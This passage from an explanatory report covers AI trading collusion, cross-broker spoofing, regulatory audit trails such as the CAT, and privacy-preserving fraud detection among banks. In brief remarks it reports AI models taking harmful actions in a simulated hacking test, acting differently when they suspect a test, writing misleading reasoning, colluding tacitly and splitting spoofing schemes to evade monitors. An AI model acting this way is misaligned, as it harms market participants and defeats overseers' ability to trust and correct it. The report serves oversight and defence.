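Real markets also change, whereas the simulation keeps the likelihood of each kind of shock constant and counts a strategy as settled only after a million rounds without change. In the cryptocurrency data that Aldridge and colleagues used, hourly price moves were 1.6 to 1.7 times as large around the opening of the US stock market as in the calmest hours. In one crash, a coin lost more than a quarter of its value in an hour. A price that would be suspicious on a calm day could be normal on a volatile one, so an algorithm might keep punishing rivals that had not cheated, or fail to detect real cheating.

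Not every simplification makes collusion look easier than it is. Price triggers became more effective when the algorithms could remember more than one past price, as any real trading system can. Collusion persisted when the two algorithms had different forgetting rates, and when the market maker also used Q-learning.

Goldstein is more confident that such results carry over to real markets. He argues that people may behave differently in a laboratory, but an AI agent cannot distinguish an experiment from a real market. This is true of Q-learning algorithms, which choose actions from a table of numbers and do not change their behaviour because they are being watched. But an experiment can still mislead, because the algorithm may face different rivals and shocks in a real market and learn different things from them.

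The argument doesn't hold for LLMs. In Anthropic's rerun of its hacking exercise, Claude models took harmful actions after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. An LLM trader that suspects a test might collude less than it would with real money, because it expects to be judged, or more, because it thinks nobody can get hurt. The sellers in the auction experiment traded unspecified "heavy metals" on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, and a current model could well notice that this was artificial. A better test would use real market data and a working trading interface, and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions being tested.

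### Has it happened?

None of these studies documents AI traders colluding in a real financial market. According to Dou and colleagues, Gary Gensler said while chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission that machines in high-frequency trading were already cooperating without human input. The claim is serious because Gensler was in a position to know, but it is not a documented case with named firms and trading records.

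The 2010 Flash Crash, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, isn't a good example either. Research cited in Aldridge's *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) found that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse as buyers and sellers withdrew. Many algorithms reacting to the same shock would be enough to explain that.

The closest real-world evidence is a study of German petrol stations, which Dou and his co-authors cite to support the claim that pricing algorithms can lead to collusion and higher prices. But petrol stations compete with the same few neighbours every day and post their prices by the road. A trader on an exchange usually can't tell who is on the other side of a trade, which makes it harder to learn how a particular rival responds.

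Before the second study appeared, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in a May 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?*, that trading algorithms based on neural networks could learn to profit by amplifying shocks. Hall wanted firms to test such algorithms alongside others in simulated markets and to set tight limits on their risks and losses. Testing them together is important because an algorithm that behaves well alone may learn to collude with others.

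The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring. Goldstein points out that researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms, so they could not easily identify collusion even if it were common. But the FMSB's members reported no fully autonomous trading systems, which suggests that few algorithms have been free to learn to collude with real money.

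## Why might a single institution miss a coordinated attack?

A bank or broker can record nearly everything its own AI systems do and block many of those systems' worst mistakes. It usually can't see what its customers do through other firms, so someone who splits a scheme among several brokers can make each part look harmless. Pooled records can expose such a scheme, but they help much less when the same news prompts customers at every firm to trade at once.

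### What one firm can record

A broker can log every login, order, cancellation and trade, and a bank can do the same for payments. AI agents require more detailed records. If an agent suddenly sells a share, the cause could be a real news story, a hidden instruction or an update to the model, and the order looks the same in each case. To find the cause, an investigator needs the text the agent read, the version of the model, a record of each time the agent used a tool (a tool call) and the name of anyone who approved the sale.

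The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, suggests in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) that firms store prompts and outputs and track which model version they used and when. The law firm Snell & Wilmer goes further in *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI*, advising firms to log tool calls, data fetches and decision paths, and to keep them as regulatory records. Tool calls are more reliable evidence than a model's written reasoning, which can mislead, as it did in Anthropic's hacking tests.

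Firms also need a history of the changes to each algorithm. *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), says that firms must approve, time-stamp and record every material change, and it lists retraining a machine-learning component as a reason to consider new tests. It also warns that small changes can add up. If weekly retraining made an algorithm's orders 1% larger each time, they would be 68% larger after a year, though no single week's change would look important.

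An intruder might try to edit these logs. Kurshan and colleagues propose tamper-evident records, which reveal any later change. A firm can make them by computing a short code, or hash, from each record and the previous record's hash. Changing an old record then changes its hash and every later one. If the firm sends the latest hash to an outside auditor every minute, an intruder can't secretly change records more than a minute old. But an intruder who controls the software that writes the log can still add false records with valid hashes.

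### Order limits and the off switch

ESMA's briefing is non-binding advice on applying existing EU rules. It followed a review of firms' pre-trade controls, which regulators began after a 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets. Most firms had such controls, but their quality varied.

The briefing distinguishes hard blocks from soft blocks, which are both limits on trading. A hard block stops any order that is too large or too far from the market price, and any algorithm that sends too many messages or repeats a trade too often. Traders must not be able to override it. A soft block has a lower threshold and warns the trader, who can still go ahead.

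Algorithms usually split large orders, so ESMA expects firms to check the total as well as each part. Suppose an agent has to buy 50,000 shares in lots of 500, but a fault makes it lose count and keep buying. Each lot passes a 500-share limit, so only a check on the running total will stop it.

US brokers have similar duties under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010). The broker must control the limits itself, even when a customer's software sends the orders, and its surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades. The limits include a cap on each customer's total credit or capital, according to SEC staff. FINRA still finds firms that run separate control systems without looking at a customer's combined activity, or that let an outside trading platform set their limits.

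British rules also require a kill switch that immediately withdraws all orders that have not yet traded, according to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys. In the EU, both the trader in charge of an algorithm and independent risk staff must watch it in real time. They may stop it in one market or shut it down completely. But a kill switch can't reverse completed trades or affect algorithms at other firms.

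### Who checks the models

Before a bank relies on a model, people who did not build it should try to find its faults. In April, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced US guidance from 2011. It calls for "effective challenge" by experts who are independent enough to object and influential enough to get the model changed.

The new guidance is not enforceable, and a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. The guidance therefore applies to a bank's conventional fraud model but not to an LLM agent that sends payments. Such agents are still subject to regulators' general expectations on risk management, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, and US regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of them. IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI* reports that FINRA's chief information officer, Steve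 Randich, has likewise said that brokers' obligations don't change because of AI. Applying general duties to AI avoids a loophole but gives banks little guidance on how to test an agent.

In Britain, the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, but some compliance staff knew too little about the algorithms to question their behaviour, and some firms considered misconduct mainly after trading, not during testing. At some firms, a few employees had to handle many alerts. This suggests the firms were better at preventing accidents than at noticing manipulation.

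### What a firm can catch alone

These controls work best when all the evidence is inside one firm. A hard block can stop an agent that adds three zeros to an order, whether the cause is a software fault or an attacker. A firm can use its logs of inputs and tool calls to trace a payment to a hidden instruction. If a firm's own algorithm learns to spoof, its surveillance staff can compare the cancelled orders with the profitable trades because the firm has both.

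A broker can also catch a customer who spoofs through a single account. The SEC alleges that one broker warned a trader named Cerisano to stop trading that appeared manipulative and eventually closed the account, and that Cerisano then continued through accounts at other brokers. Cerisano agreed to a court judgment without admitting the allegations.

### One scheme, three brokers

Suppose a trader has accounts at brokers A, B and C and wants to sell 2,000 shares through C. The best bid in the market is £9.99. Each broker blocks any order for more than 10,000 shares.

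| Time | Broker | What the customer does |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | A | Bids for 6,000 shares at £9.98 |
| 10:00:01 | B | Bids for 6,000 shares at £9.98 |
| 10:00:04 | C | Sells 2,000 shares at £10.02 |
| 10:00:05 | A and B | Cancels both bids |

As in ordinary spoofing, the false bids push other traders' bids up, here to £10.02. The trader earns 3p more per share, or £60 in total. Repeating this 40 times a day would bring in £2,400.

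Brokers A and B each see a customer bid slightly below the market price and then apparently change their mind, and neither sees any profit. Broker C sees an ordinary sale and no cancelled orders. Only the combined record shows that the same person bid for 12,000 shares, bought none and sold 2,000 while the bids were raising the price. Broker A might become suspicious after dozens of cancellations, but the trader could rotate the brokers' roles or open more accounts. The exchange receives all the orders but may not know that one person owns all three accounts.

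Real schemes have followed this pattern. In Cerisano's case, the SEC describes "helper" accounts for the deceptive orders and a "winner" account at another broker for the profitable ones, so that no broker could see all the orders. This year, the SEC similarly alleged that a trader named Wang placed deceptive orders at one brokerage and traded at another.

Such schemes can be large and last for years. In 2016, the SEC accused two traders, Taub and Shmalo, of making more than $26 million by manipulating over 2,000 stocks through dozens of accounts. Their bursts of trading usually lasted less than five minutes. In a 2021 complaint, the SEC alleged that another trader, O'Brien, ran a scheme from 2015 to 2020 through accounts at different brokerages, all in the name of O'Brien or O'Brien's wife. The names on those accounts were genuine, but each brokerage had records only of the trading in its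 own accounts.

These cases involve human traders, but an AI agent could run the same scheme. It could manage more accounts than a person and vary the size and timing of each order to avoid an obvious pattern.

A firm can also miss coordinated activity in its own records if it doesn't combine them. FINRA has found that some brokers don't look for patterns across customers, several days of trading or different types of alert. Kurshan and colleagues point out that several AI agents at one firm could each carry out part of a spoofing scheme, and that monitors attached to the individual agents would miss it. They propose combining orders across the firm, and then having regulators look for patterns across firms.

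Even a firm that discovered the whole scheme could stop only its own part. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) argue that interactions between organisations' agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address. Tacit collusion is an example, because each firm's log records only its own algorithm choosing a profitable price.

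### Adding up weak signals

The three-broker scheme becomes visible when someone links particular orders. Pooling data can also reveal an attack by adding up changes too small for any one firm to notice.

Suppose 16 brokers each receive an average of 100 orders a minute to sell a certain share. The number varies from minute to minute, with a standard deviation (a measure of the usual distance from the average) of 10. During an attack, each broker receives 110, which is one standard deviation above the average. Random variation alone would produce at least that many orders in about one minute in six, so no broker would have much reason to investigate.

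Together, the brokers receive 1,760 orders instead of 1,600. The 16 increases add up fully, but the random variation partly cancels out, because some brokers are unusually busy while others are unusually quiet. If the variation at each broker is independent, the standard deviation of the total is √16 × 10 = 40. The extra 160 orders are therefore four standard deviations above normal. Measured in units of one broker's standard deviation, the calculation is:

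16 / √16 = 4

If the totals followed a bell curve, a total this high would occur by chance in only about one minute in 30,000. Real trading has more extreme moments than a bell curve predicts, so a monitor should not take that figure literally.

News makes the signal weaker. After a profit warning, customers at all 16 brokers may sell together, so the variation no longer cancels out as well. Suppose the correlation between any two brokers is 0.2, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means they move together perfectly. Each of the 16 brokers still contributes 1 to the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. Each of the 16 × 15 = 240 ordered pairs of brokers now adds another 0.2:

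variance = 16 + 240 × 0.2 = 64

The standard deviation is √64 = 8, so the pooled signal is only 16 / 8 = 2 standard deviations. On a bell curve, chance would produce a signal at least that large in about one minute in 44.

Adding more brokers hardly helps when their variation is correlated. If they varied independently, 100 brokers would give a signal of 10 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.2, they would give about 2.2, and no number of brokers could raise the signal above 1/√0.2, or about 2.24.

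Accounting for the news helps more. If a monitor could estimate how many sales the profit warning would normally cause and reduce the remaining correlation to 0.02, the signal from 16 brokers would rise to about 3.5. But the monitor can't just subtract the average increase across those brokers, because the attack raised sales at all of them and would be removed along with the news. The monitor needs an outside comparison, such as earlier profit warnings or trading in similar shares that the attackers did not target.

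AI could make firms' behavior more correlated if many of them use the same model. Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, a bank should consider how its models depend on common data or methods, but it may not know how many competitors depend on them too. The SEC's examiners plan to assess risks from outside suppliers and shared technologies in fiscal year 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities*. Pooled records of model versions would help investigators see whether firms that acted alike were running the same software.

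Pooling can hide an attack on a single firm. If one broker's signal is four standard deviations above normal and the other 15 are exactly normal, the pooled signal is only 4 / √16 = 1 standard deviation above normal, even if the brokers' signals vary independently. Firms therefore still need their own monitors.

### What pooled records can miss

To link the orders in a split scheme, an investigator has to know who controls each account, and the name on the account can mislead. The SEC alleges that a trader named Khachatryan opened accounts in other people's names after brokers restricted or closed earlier ones. FINRA describes criminals who take over an account that is correctly in a customer's name, sell the customer's investments and use the money to buy shares whose price they are trying to inflate. Investigators may therefore also have to check where the money came from or which device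 someone used to log in.

A missing firm can completely hide a scheme split across several firms. If broker C doesn't share its records, the records of A and B show only cancelled bids. Missing firms weaken the statistical signal less, from 4 to about 3.5 if four of the 16 brokers are missing and the variation is independent. Other firms do report, but FINRA continues to find late, incomplete and inaccurate reports to the Consolidated Audit Trail, a US database of orders and trades, according to ACA Group's *FINRA Releases 2026 Oversight Report Highlighting AI, Cybersecurity, and Compliance Risks*.

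The institutions' clocks also have to be synchronized. If broker C's clock is five seconds slow, the broker records the sale at 09:59:59, before either bid, so the bids seem unrelated to it. An investigator can allow for such errors by searching a longer period around each trade, but will also find more innocent orders that came at about the same time by chance.

Finally, an intruder or a dishonest employee may have falsified a firm's logs. Pooling logs can help, because a trade or a payment between banks leaves records at more than one institution. If broker C deletes the sale from its log, the exchange still has a record of it. But there may be no outside copy of the text an agent read or the tool calls it made inside the firm, so those records need the strongest protection against tampering.

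## How do regulators trace trading across brokers and exchanges?

For US shares and options, regulators already have the combined record that brokers A, B and C lacked. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) collects orders, cancellations and trades from US exchanges and brokers. Regulators can use it to see that a customer who bid through two brokers sold through a third. But fully linked records take six days to arrive. The database also leaves out futures, which were central to the crash that led the United States to build it.

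### Following an order

US shares and options trade on 29 exchanges. Shares also trade on about 40 private systems and through hundreds of brokers that fill customers' orders themselves, according to a comment letter from FINRA (2026). An order may pass through several firms before it trades, and each has to report what it did. In simplified form, an order that goes through two brokers leaves these records:

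| Step | Who reports it | Codes in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Customer places the order | Broker A | Account 55, order A1 |
| A sends it to B | Broker A | A1, sent as R1 |
| B receives it | Broker B | R1, now order B7 |
| B sends it to an exchange | Broker B | B7, sent as R2 |
| The exchange receives it and it trades | Exchange | R2, trade T9 |

R1 appears in both brokers' reports, and R2 appears in both broker B's and the exchange's, so the database can link all the reports. The operator then gives the whole chain a single identifier. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) calls this a "daisy chain approach". If the customer cancels the order, the chain also includes the cancellation, which is essential for finding spoofers.

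FINRA's *6830. Industry Member Data Reporting* lists the details a broker must report when it first receives an order. They include a code for the customer's account, a code for the order, the broker's identifier, the date and time, and the order's terms, such as price and size.

Both the sender and the receiver report each transfer of an order, which makes it harder for a firm to hide the order. Some trading firms want to drop the duplicate reports to save money.

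### Clocks, volume and delay

Exchanges must keep their clocks within 100 microseconds (millionths of a second) of the official US atomic clock. Brokers must stay within 50 milliseconds (thousandths of a second), or one second for orders they handle manually, according to the CAT NMS Plan's *Standards for Self Reporting Deviations of Clock Synchronization Standards to FINRA CAT* (2020). Two brokers' clocks can therefore differ by up to 100 milliseconds.

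That wouldn't matter in the three-broker scheme, where the steps were at least a second apart, but many algorithms react much faster. For those, investigators can use the exchange's timestamps, which have a tolerance 500 times smaller. Brokers whose systems record finer times must report them, down to the nanosecond, according to a rule notice in the Federal Register (2020). The finer times help investigators put events at one broker in order, but they don't correct for an inaccurate clock.

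The CAT took in 154 trillion events in 2024, or about 610 billion per trading day. The estimate in the plan that the SEC approved in 2016 was 58 billion per day. Options account for a large part of the difference. According to SEC staff, the typical daily number of options quotes rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025.

The CAT NMS Plan's *Monthly CAT Update* (2026) put brokers' error rate in March at 0.46% for shares and 0.14% for options. With so many records, even these low rates mean many errors, so an investigator can't assume that an order with no recorded cancellation was still open.

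Firms must report each day's activity to the CAT by 8 a.m. the next day. Regulators can see the raw data on the second day, firms have until the third to correct their errors, and the corrected, linked records are ready on the sixth. Until this year, the operator also produced provisional links before then, but it now does so only when a regulator asks. Regulators therefore use the CAT to investigate manipulation afterwards. Exchanges and brokers can watch their own orders live, so they are responsible for stopping manipulation in progress.

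Only staff at the SEC, FINRA and the exchanges may use the data, and only for regulatory work. FINRA uses it to look for spoofing, insider trading and manipulation that involves more than one product, and to decide which brokers to examine.

### Finding one person behind several accounts

The CAT also has a customer code that shows when two orders came from the same person, which linking the steps of each order can't do. Two rounds of hashing turn a customer's social security number into a code that is the same at every broker, and the number itself never enters the database. In the three-broker scheme, the false bids and the sale would all have the same customer code.

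FINRA reports that the code has revealed coordinated trading through accounts at different brokers when nothing else in the data linked the accounts. Some trading that looked suspicious in a single account also turned out to have an innocent explanation once staff used the code to see the customer's other accounts, so they closed the matter without contacting any broker.

FINRA doesn't say how many such cases there are, and it isn't a neutral source because one of its subsidiaries runs the database. But industry groups that want a cheaper CAT also opposed a proposal to drop the code, which suggests that the code is useful.

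The code fails when a manipulator uses accounts in other people's names, as the SEC alleges Khachatryan did. An investigator then has to start from the trading itself. Suppose two accounts each trade a certain share in 60 different seconds of a trading day, which has 23,400 seconds. If their timing were random and unrelated, the expected number of seconds in which both traded would be:

60 × 60 / 23,400 ≈ 0.15

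That is about once every six or seven days. If it happens 20 times in one day, chance is a poor explanation, but both customers may be following the same news or trading signal.

Opposite positions are harder to explain as a shared reaction, because customers who react alike usually trade in the same direction. An investigator might find that one account repeatedly cancels large bids just after the other sells, or that one keeps buying what the other is selling. But market makers also take the other side of many trades, so the investigator still needs evidence of common control, such as a shared device, bank account or address. The CAT doesn't contain this evidence, so the investigator has to get it from the brokers.

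### The Flash Crash and Navinder Sarao

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell almost 1,000 points, then recovered much of the loss before the market closed. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures, took nearly five months to publish a full account. They focused on an investment firm's automated program that sold 75,000 stock-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion, when buyers were already scarce. The selling then spread from futures to shares.

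Investigators had trouble reconstructing share trading during the 2010 flash crash. FINRA's audit trail at the time received orders from brokers but not directly from exchanges, and it didn't cover options. FINRA had to obtain each exchange's records under a separate agreement and convert them to a common format. The SEC later concluded that the existing data could not be used to reconstruct that day's order books accurately or completely. In 2012, it ordered the exchanges and FINRA to build the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), which they finished in July 2024.

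The 2010 account did not mention Navinder Sarao, who traded futures on the S&P 500 index from a house in west London. US authorities charged him in April 2015, almost five years after the crash. They alleged that on the day of the crash his program had kept very large sell orders near the market price for more than two hours, changing them over 19,000 times so that they would not trade. In 2016 Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud and agreed to give up about $12.9 million, and in 2020 he was sentenced to a year of home confinement. How much the false orders contributed to the crash is still disputed, partly because he had switched the program off shortly before the steepest fall.

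The crash is a good reason for the CAT, but Sarao's case, which people often cite alongside it, is not. Sarao traded futures on a single exchange, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which had a record of every order and had questioned some of his trading before the crash. Scattered records therefore can't explain most of the five-year delay, and the CAT would not have helped much because it doesn't cover futures.

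### Jane Street and India's bank index

In July 2025, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) accused the US trading firm Jane Street of manipulating Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares. Business Today's *Jane Street vs Sebi* (2026) reports that SEBI alleged one Jane Street company bought large amounts of bank shares to push up the index while another placed related bets in derivatives. Many of those bets were options positions that would gain when the index fell. The New Indian Express' *SAT postpones Jane Street hearing to Feb '25* (2026) reports that the alleged pattern occurred on 21 days when options expired. The index level on an expiry day determines what the options pay.

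Suppose a firm buys bank shares all morning and pushes the index from 50,000 to 50,500. While the index is high, it builds an options position that gains ₹2 million for every point the index falls. In the afternoon, the firm sells the shares at a loss of ₹100 million, and the index drops back to 50,000. The options gain 500 × ₹2 million = ₹1 billion, so the firm makes ₹900 million overall.

An investigator would need both the share and options records to make sense of the alleged scheme. The share trades alone would show a firm losing money by buying high and selling low, with no apparent motive for manipulation, while the options records alone would show only a successful bet.

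Jane Street denies manipulation and has described its trades as index arbitrage, which means profiting when share and option prices are inconsistent with each other. An arbitrageur also buys in one market, sells in the other and often loses money on one side. But the two positions should be about the same size, so that if the index falls, the loss on one roughly cancels the gain on the other. In the example, the options gain ten times what the shares lose, so the firm profits from the fall itself. An investigator needs the size and timing of every position to distinguish arbitrage from manipulation.

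Over the period SEBI examined, Jane Street made a total of about ₹444 billion on index options and lost about ₹77 billion on shares and futures. SEBI considers ₹48.4 billion (about $567 million) of the gains unlawful, according to Republic Business' *Securities Appellate Tribunal Directs SEBI to Justify Denial of Documents* (2025).

The authorities disagreed about Jane Street's trading even with records from both markets. The National Stock Exchange in November 2024 and SEBI's own surveillance department a month later reportedly found no evidence that the firm had moved the index to benefit its options. Their reviews covered 16 and 17 of the 27 months in SEBI's later order, according to Mint's *Jane Street seeks Sebi-NSE correspondence in market manipulation case*. The missing months may explain part of the disagreement, but the authorities may also have judged the same trades differently.

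SEBI barred Jane Street from trading in India, then lifted the ban after the firm deposited the disputed sum in an escrow account. Jane Street has appealed for more documents, including order logs that identify who was on the other side of its trades. SEBI replies that those names are irrelevant because it doesn't accuse Jane Street of colluding with them. Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* reported that on 21 October 2026 the tribunal reserved its decision on the documents. SEBI was still investigating, and no court has ruled on whether Jane Street manipulated the index.

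The CAT would show a US regulator the share and options trades in a scheme like this one. But SEBI also alleges that Jane Street used futures to support the index, and the SEC would need to get records of those trades from the futures exchange or the CFTC.

### What Europe and the UK collect

The EU requires investment firms to send their national regulator a report on each completed trade by the end of the next working day. The UK kept the same basic design after leaving the EU. These reports cover more products than the CAT and identify customers directly, but they leave out orders that never result in a trade.

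| | US audit trail | EU and UK transaction reports |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled orders | Included | Kept by trading venues |
| Customer | Anonymous code | National identity number or company code |
| Exchange-traded futures | Not included | Included |
| Algorithm | No field that names it | Code chosen by the firm |

A European regulator would therefore find it easier to connect share trades with index futures, as in the Jane Street case, and could look up the customer immediately. Finding a spoofer would take more work, because the reports would show only the 2,000 shares sold through broker C. The regulator would have to get the cancelled bids from each venue where the trader placed them, and venues must keep these records for five years. Brokers and venues must also report suspicious orders, but brokers A and B might not find their parts of the scheme suspicious.

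In the EU, ESMA runs a system that passes reports between national regulators. If a French firm trades a share whose main market is in Germany, the German regulator receives the report automatically. The UK lost access to this system when it left the single market at the end of 2020, so British and EU authorities now share records under cooperation agreements.

Most other countries also rely on requests. More than 120 authorities have signed an agreement, drawn up by the International Organization of Securities Commissions, to help each other obtain trading and account records. But a regulator normally has to know what to ask for, so the agreement works well when the regulator already suspects a particular trader and is much less useful for discovering a scheme whose parts all look harmless.

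### Court rulings, cuts and a takeover

The CAT has had funding problems for much of the past two years. In July 2025, a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's 2023 funding plan after a challenge by the trading firm Citadel Securities and the American Securities Association, a trade group. The plan let exchanges pass their share of the cost on to brokers, which the court found the SEC had not adequately justified, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. Fee collection stopped, but the ruling did not shut down the database. The exchanges and FINRA had already lent the project $915 million.

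In March 2026, the SEC approved a two-year replacement that divides the cost of each trade equally among the buyer's broker, the seller's broker, and the exchange or FINRA. Opponents went back to court the same month.

The SEC has also removed personal data. It stopped the collection of social security numbers in 2020. In February 2025, it ended the requirement to report the names, addresses and birth years of US individuals, because hackers could use them to impersonate customers, according to the SEC's *Exemption From The Requirement To Report Certain Personally Identifiable Information* (2025). In January 2026, it extended the exemption to foreign customers and companies and let the operator delete the details already in its records.

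Other changes have made the database cheaper to run. Its yearly budget was $248 million at the start of 2025, more than four times the SEC's 2016 estimate of $55.8 million. FINRA puts the latest 2026 budget at about $147 million.

One of the cost-saving changes could make older trades harder to investigate. An SEC release that RegAlert reposted says the CAT's operator may now delete all data more than three years old. US authorities charged Sarao almost five years after the crash, and the SEC sued O'Brien in 2021 over a scheme that allegedly began in 2015. In a similar case today, the earliest trades could be deleted from the CAT before investigators knew to look for them. Investigators might still find some of the records at brokers and exchanges, but they would have to link them again.

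On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed taking direct control of the CAT and paying for it with money from Congress. Firms would still report largely the same information, and exchanges and FINRA would keep their access, according to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*. The public has 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register. When the SEC was still considering the idea, Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of consolidated audit trail* reported that changes were unlikely before late 2027.

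### Is it worth the cost and the intrusion?

Brokers object to the cost of the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) and to who controls it. In *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, SIFMA, a trade group for the securities industry, blames insular decision-making for large cost overruns. FINRA largely agrees. Four groups of exchanges hold 21 of the 28 votes on the committee that runs the CAT, and as few as two of those groups can block major decisions. The SEC's proposal would solve this problem by abolishing the committee, but it would not eliminate the cost. The SEC recovers its budget through fees on exchanges and FINRA, which are likely to pass them on to brokers and their customers.

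The exchanges told the SEC that there is "no realistic fallback" if the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is shut down (Corso, 2026, *SEC Urged To Adopt CAT To Fix Market Surveillance Tool*). The older system that regulators use to request data from brokers covers only completed trades, so it can't show a spoofer's cancelled orders.

The cost also looks smaller relative to the amount traded. Americans traded about $828 billion of shares a day in 2025, so a $147 million budget comes to roughly 70 cents per million dollars traded. That excludes what brokers spend on their own reporting. Judging the cost fairly would also require knowing how much manipulation the CAT has helped uncover, and neither FINRA nor the SEC has given a figure.

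The privacy objection is harder to answer. The American Securities Association argues that collecting investors' personal data violated the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. With names removed, a hacker who stole the database could not easily tell whose trades it contained. But the customer code still lets an official follow one person's trading across every broker and then ask a broker for the name. The SEC has asked the public how to stop its staff from targeting someone out of personal or political hostility. It already restricts and logs access, which may deter such misuse but can't rule it out.

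Removing names has also shifted some of the risk to the older request system. Regulators now get names mainly through that system, which gives brokers ten business days to reply. One industry commenter warned the SEC that a single reply could contain tens or hundreds of thousands of unencrypted social security numbers. FINRA wants to replace these requests with a system that returns only the identity behind a particular account code. Regulators could then identify a suspect without collecting everyone else's details, which seems a better compromise than either the original design or the current one.

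### What the records leave out

FINRA notes that trades in a US security don't have to be reported to the CAT if they involve no US exchange or broker. A manipulator could therefore trade a company's shares on an exchange outside the US to move their US price, then profit from trades on a US exchange. The CAT would show the profitable trades but not the foreign trades that moved the price.

The CAT has a similar gap for cryptocurrencies. It covers US-listed funds that hold bitcoin, and options on those funds, but not bitcoin itself. If someone pushed up the price of bitcoin on an overseas platform and then sold shares of one of those funds in the United States, the CAT would show only a well-timed sale. Many crypto transactions appear on public blockchains, but trades inside a large platform usually don't, so a regulator needs the platform's records to see them.

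Among US derivatives, futures are the most important gap, because stock-index futures and shares move together closely. The CFTC and the futures exchanges keep detailed futures records, but in separate systems with different customer codes. Records of swaps and other privately negotiated derivatives are in yet other databases.

The CAT also leaves out corporate bonds, where algorithms may collude more easily. Dealers report completed bond trades to FINRA, but not every price they quote, and much of the evidence of collusion would be in quotes that no customer accepted.

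None of these systems records which AI model generated an order. The EU and UK reports come closest, with codes for the algorithm that made the investment decision and the one that carried it out. But each firm chooses its own codes. If agents at 50 firms ran on the same LLM and all sold within a minute, the reports would show 50 unrelated codes. Unless regulators adopt a common identifier, they would have to ask all 50 firms which model they had used, and would get the exact version only from firms that had recorded it.

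## How can banks compare payments and attack warnings without exposing customers?

A fraudster persuades a customer of bank A to send £9,000 to an account at bank B. Ten minutes later, the owner of that account, who earns a fee for moving stolen money, sends £4,400 to each of two accounts at bank C, whose owners withdraw it in cash. Bank A sees a customer pay someone new. Bank B sees money arrive and leave, as it does when an honest customer pays a deposit on a house. Bank C sees two ordinary payments arrive. The whole chain is visible only to someone who can follow the money through all three banks, much as US regulators can follow a share order from broker to broker.

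Banks can't simply show each other their customers' payments, because a year of payments can reveal where someone works, which doctor they see and which causes they support. They can instead send coded records to a central pool, share what their fraud models have learned, or calculate an answer from data that stays encrypted or split up. Methods that show more of a chain of payments usually also reveal more about innocent customers.

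### Putting the records in one place

In a central pool, each bank replaces names and account numbers with codes, then sends its payment records to one operator. The operator treats each account as a point and each payment as a line between two points. It then looks for patterns that money launderers use, such as many accounts paying into one that is quickly emptied.

Like the customer codes in the US audit trail, these codes must match across institutions. But if banks make them by hashing account numbers, anyone who knows the method can hash every possible number and look for matches. A ten-digit account number has only 10 billion possible values, and a computer with a good graphics card can try them all within minutes. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this, as long as nobody leaks the key.

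Even with perfect codes, the payments can identify a customer. If only one account receives a salary from the village school and pays rent to a particular landlord, a neighbour may recognise its owner. Banks can add random noise to the figures before sharing them, a technique called local differential privacy. The £4,400 payments might then appear as £4,310 and £4,520. Adding more noise gives customers more protection but makes criminals harder to find.

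A dishonest employee could corrupt the pool by leaving out accounts or inventing payments. The operator can catch some of this by comparing two banks' records of the same payment, but it can't check a cash deposit that way, since only one bank sees it. A pool also gives hackers a single place to steal everyone's records.

### Sharing lessons instead of records

Federated learning keeps the records at each bank. A coordinator sends every bank the same fraud model. Each bank trains its copy on its own customers' payments and returns only the updated numbers inside the model. The coordinator averages these and sends the result back to all the banks for another round of training.

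One of those numbers might be the weight the model gives to money leaving an account within an hour. If the three banks return weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4, the average is 0.4. Bank A, which had seen few such cases, now benefits from bank B's experience.

But the banks have shared only a general lesson. Bank C's model may learn to flag accounts that empty quickly, but it still can't trace these two payments back to a victim at bank A.

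BIS's *Project Aurora* (2023) warns that an attacker might reconstruct some of the original data from the updates. A dishonest bank can also poison the shared model. If bank C returns −2.0 instead of 0.4, the average becomes (0.2 + 0.6 − 2.0) / 3 = −0.4, and every bank's model starts to treat a quick withdrawal as a sign of honesty. The coordinator could take the median instead, which would be 0.2, or reject extreme values. Both defences are easiest when the coordinator can see each bank's update, but banks would prefer to hide their updates.

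### A sum that hides its parts

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers. The answer is encrypted too, and only someone with the key can read it. Secure multi-party computation instead splits each number into random pieces and gives them to different participants.

Suppose the three banks have had 3, 5 and 4 fraud alerts about payments to the same company. They have agreed to investigate any company with at least 10 alerts in total, but none wants its rivals to see its count. Each bank splits its count into three random shares, keeping only the last two digits of any sum. Bank A, for example, splits 3 into 41, 78 and 84, which add up to 203, or 03.

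| | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A splits 3 | 41 | 78 | 84 |
| Bank B splits 5 | 17 | 62 | 26 |
| Bank C splits 4 | 90 | 33 | 81 |
| Column total, last two digits | 48 | 73 | 91 |
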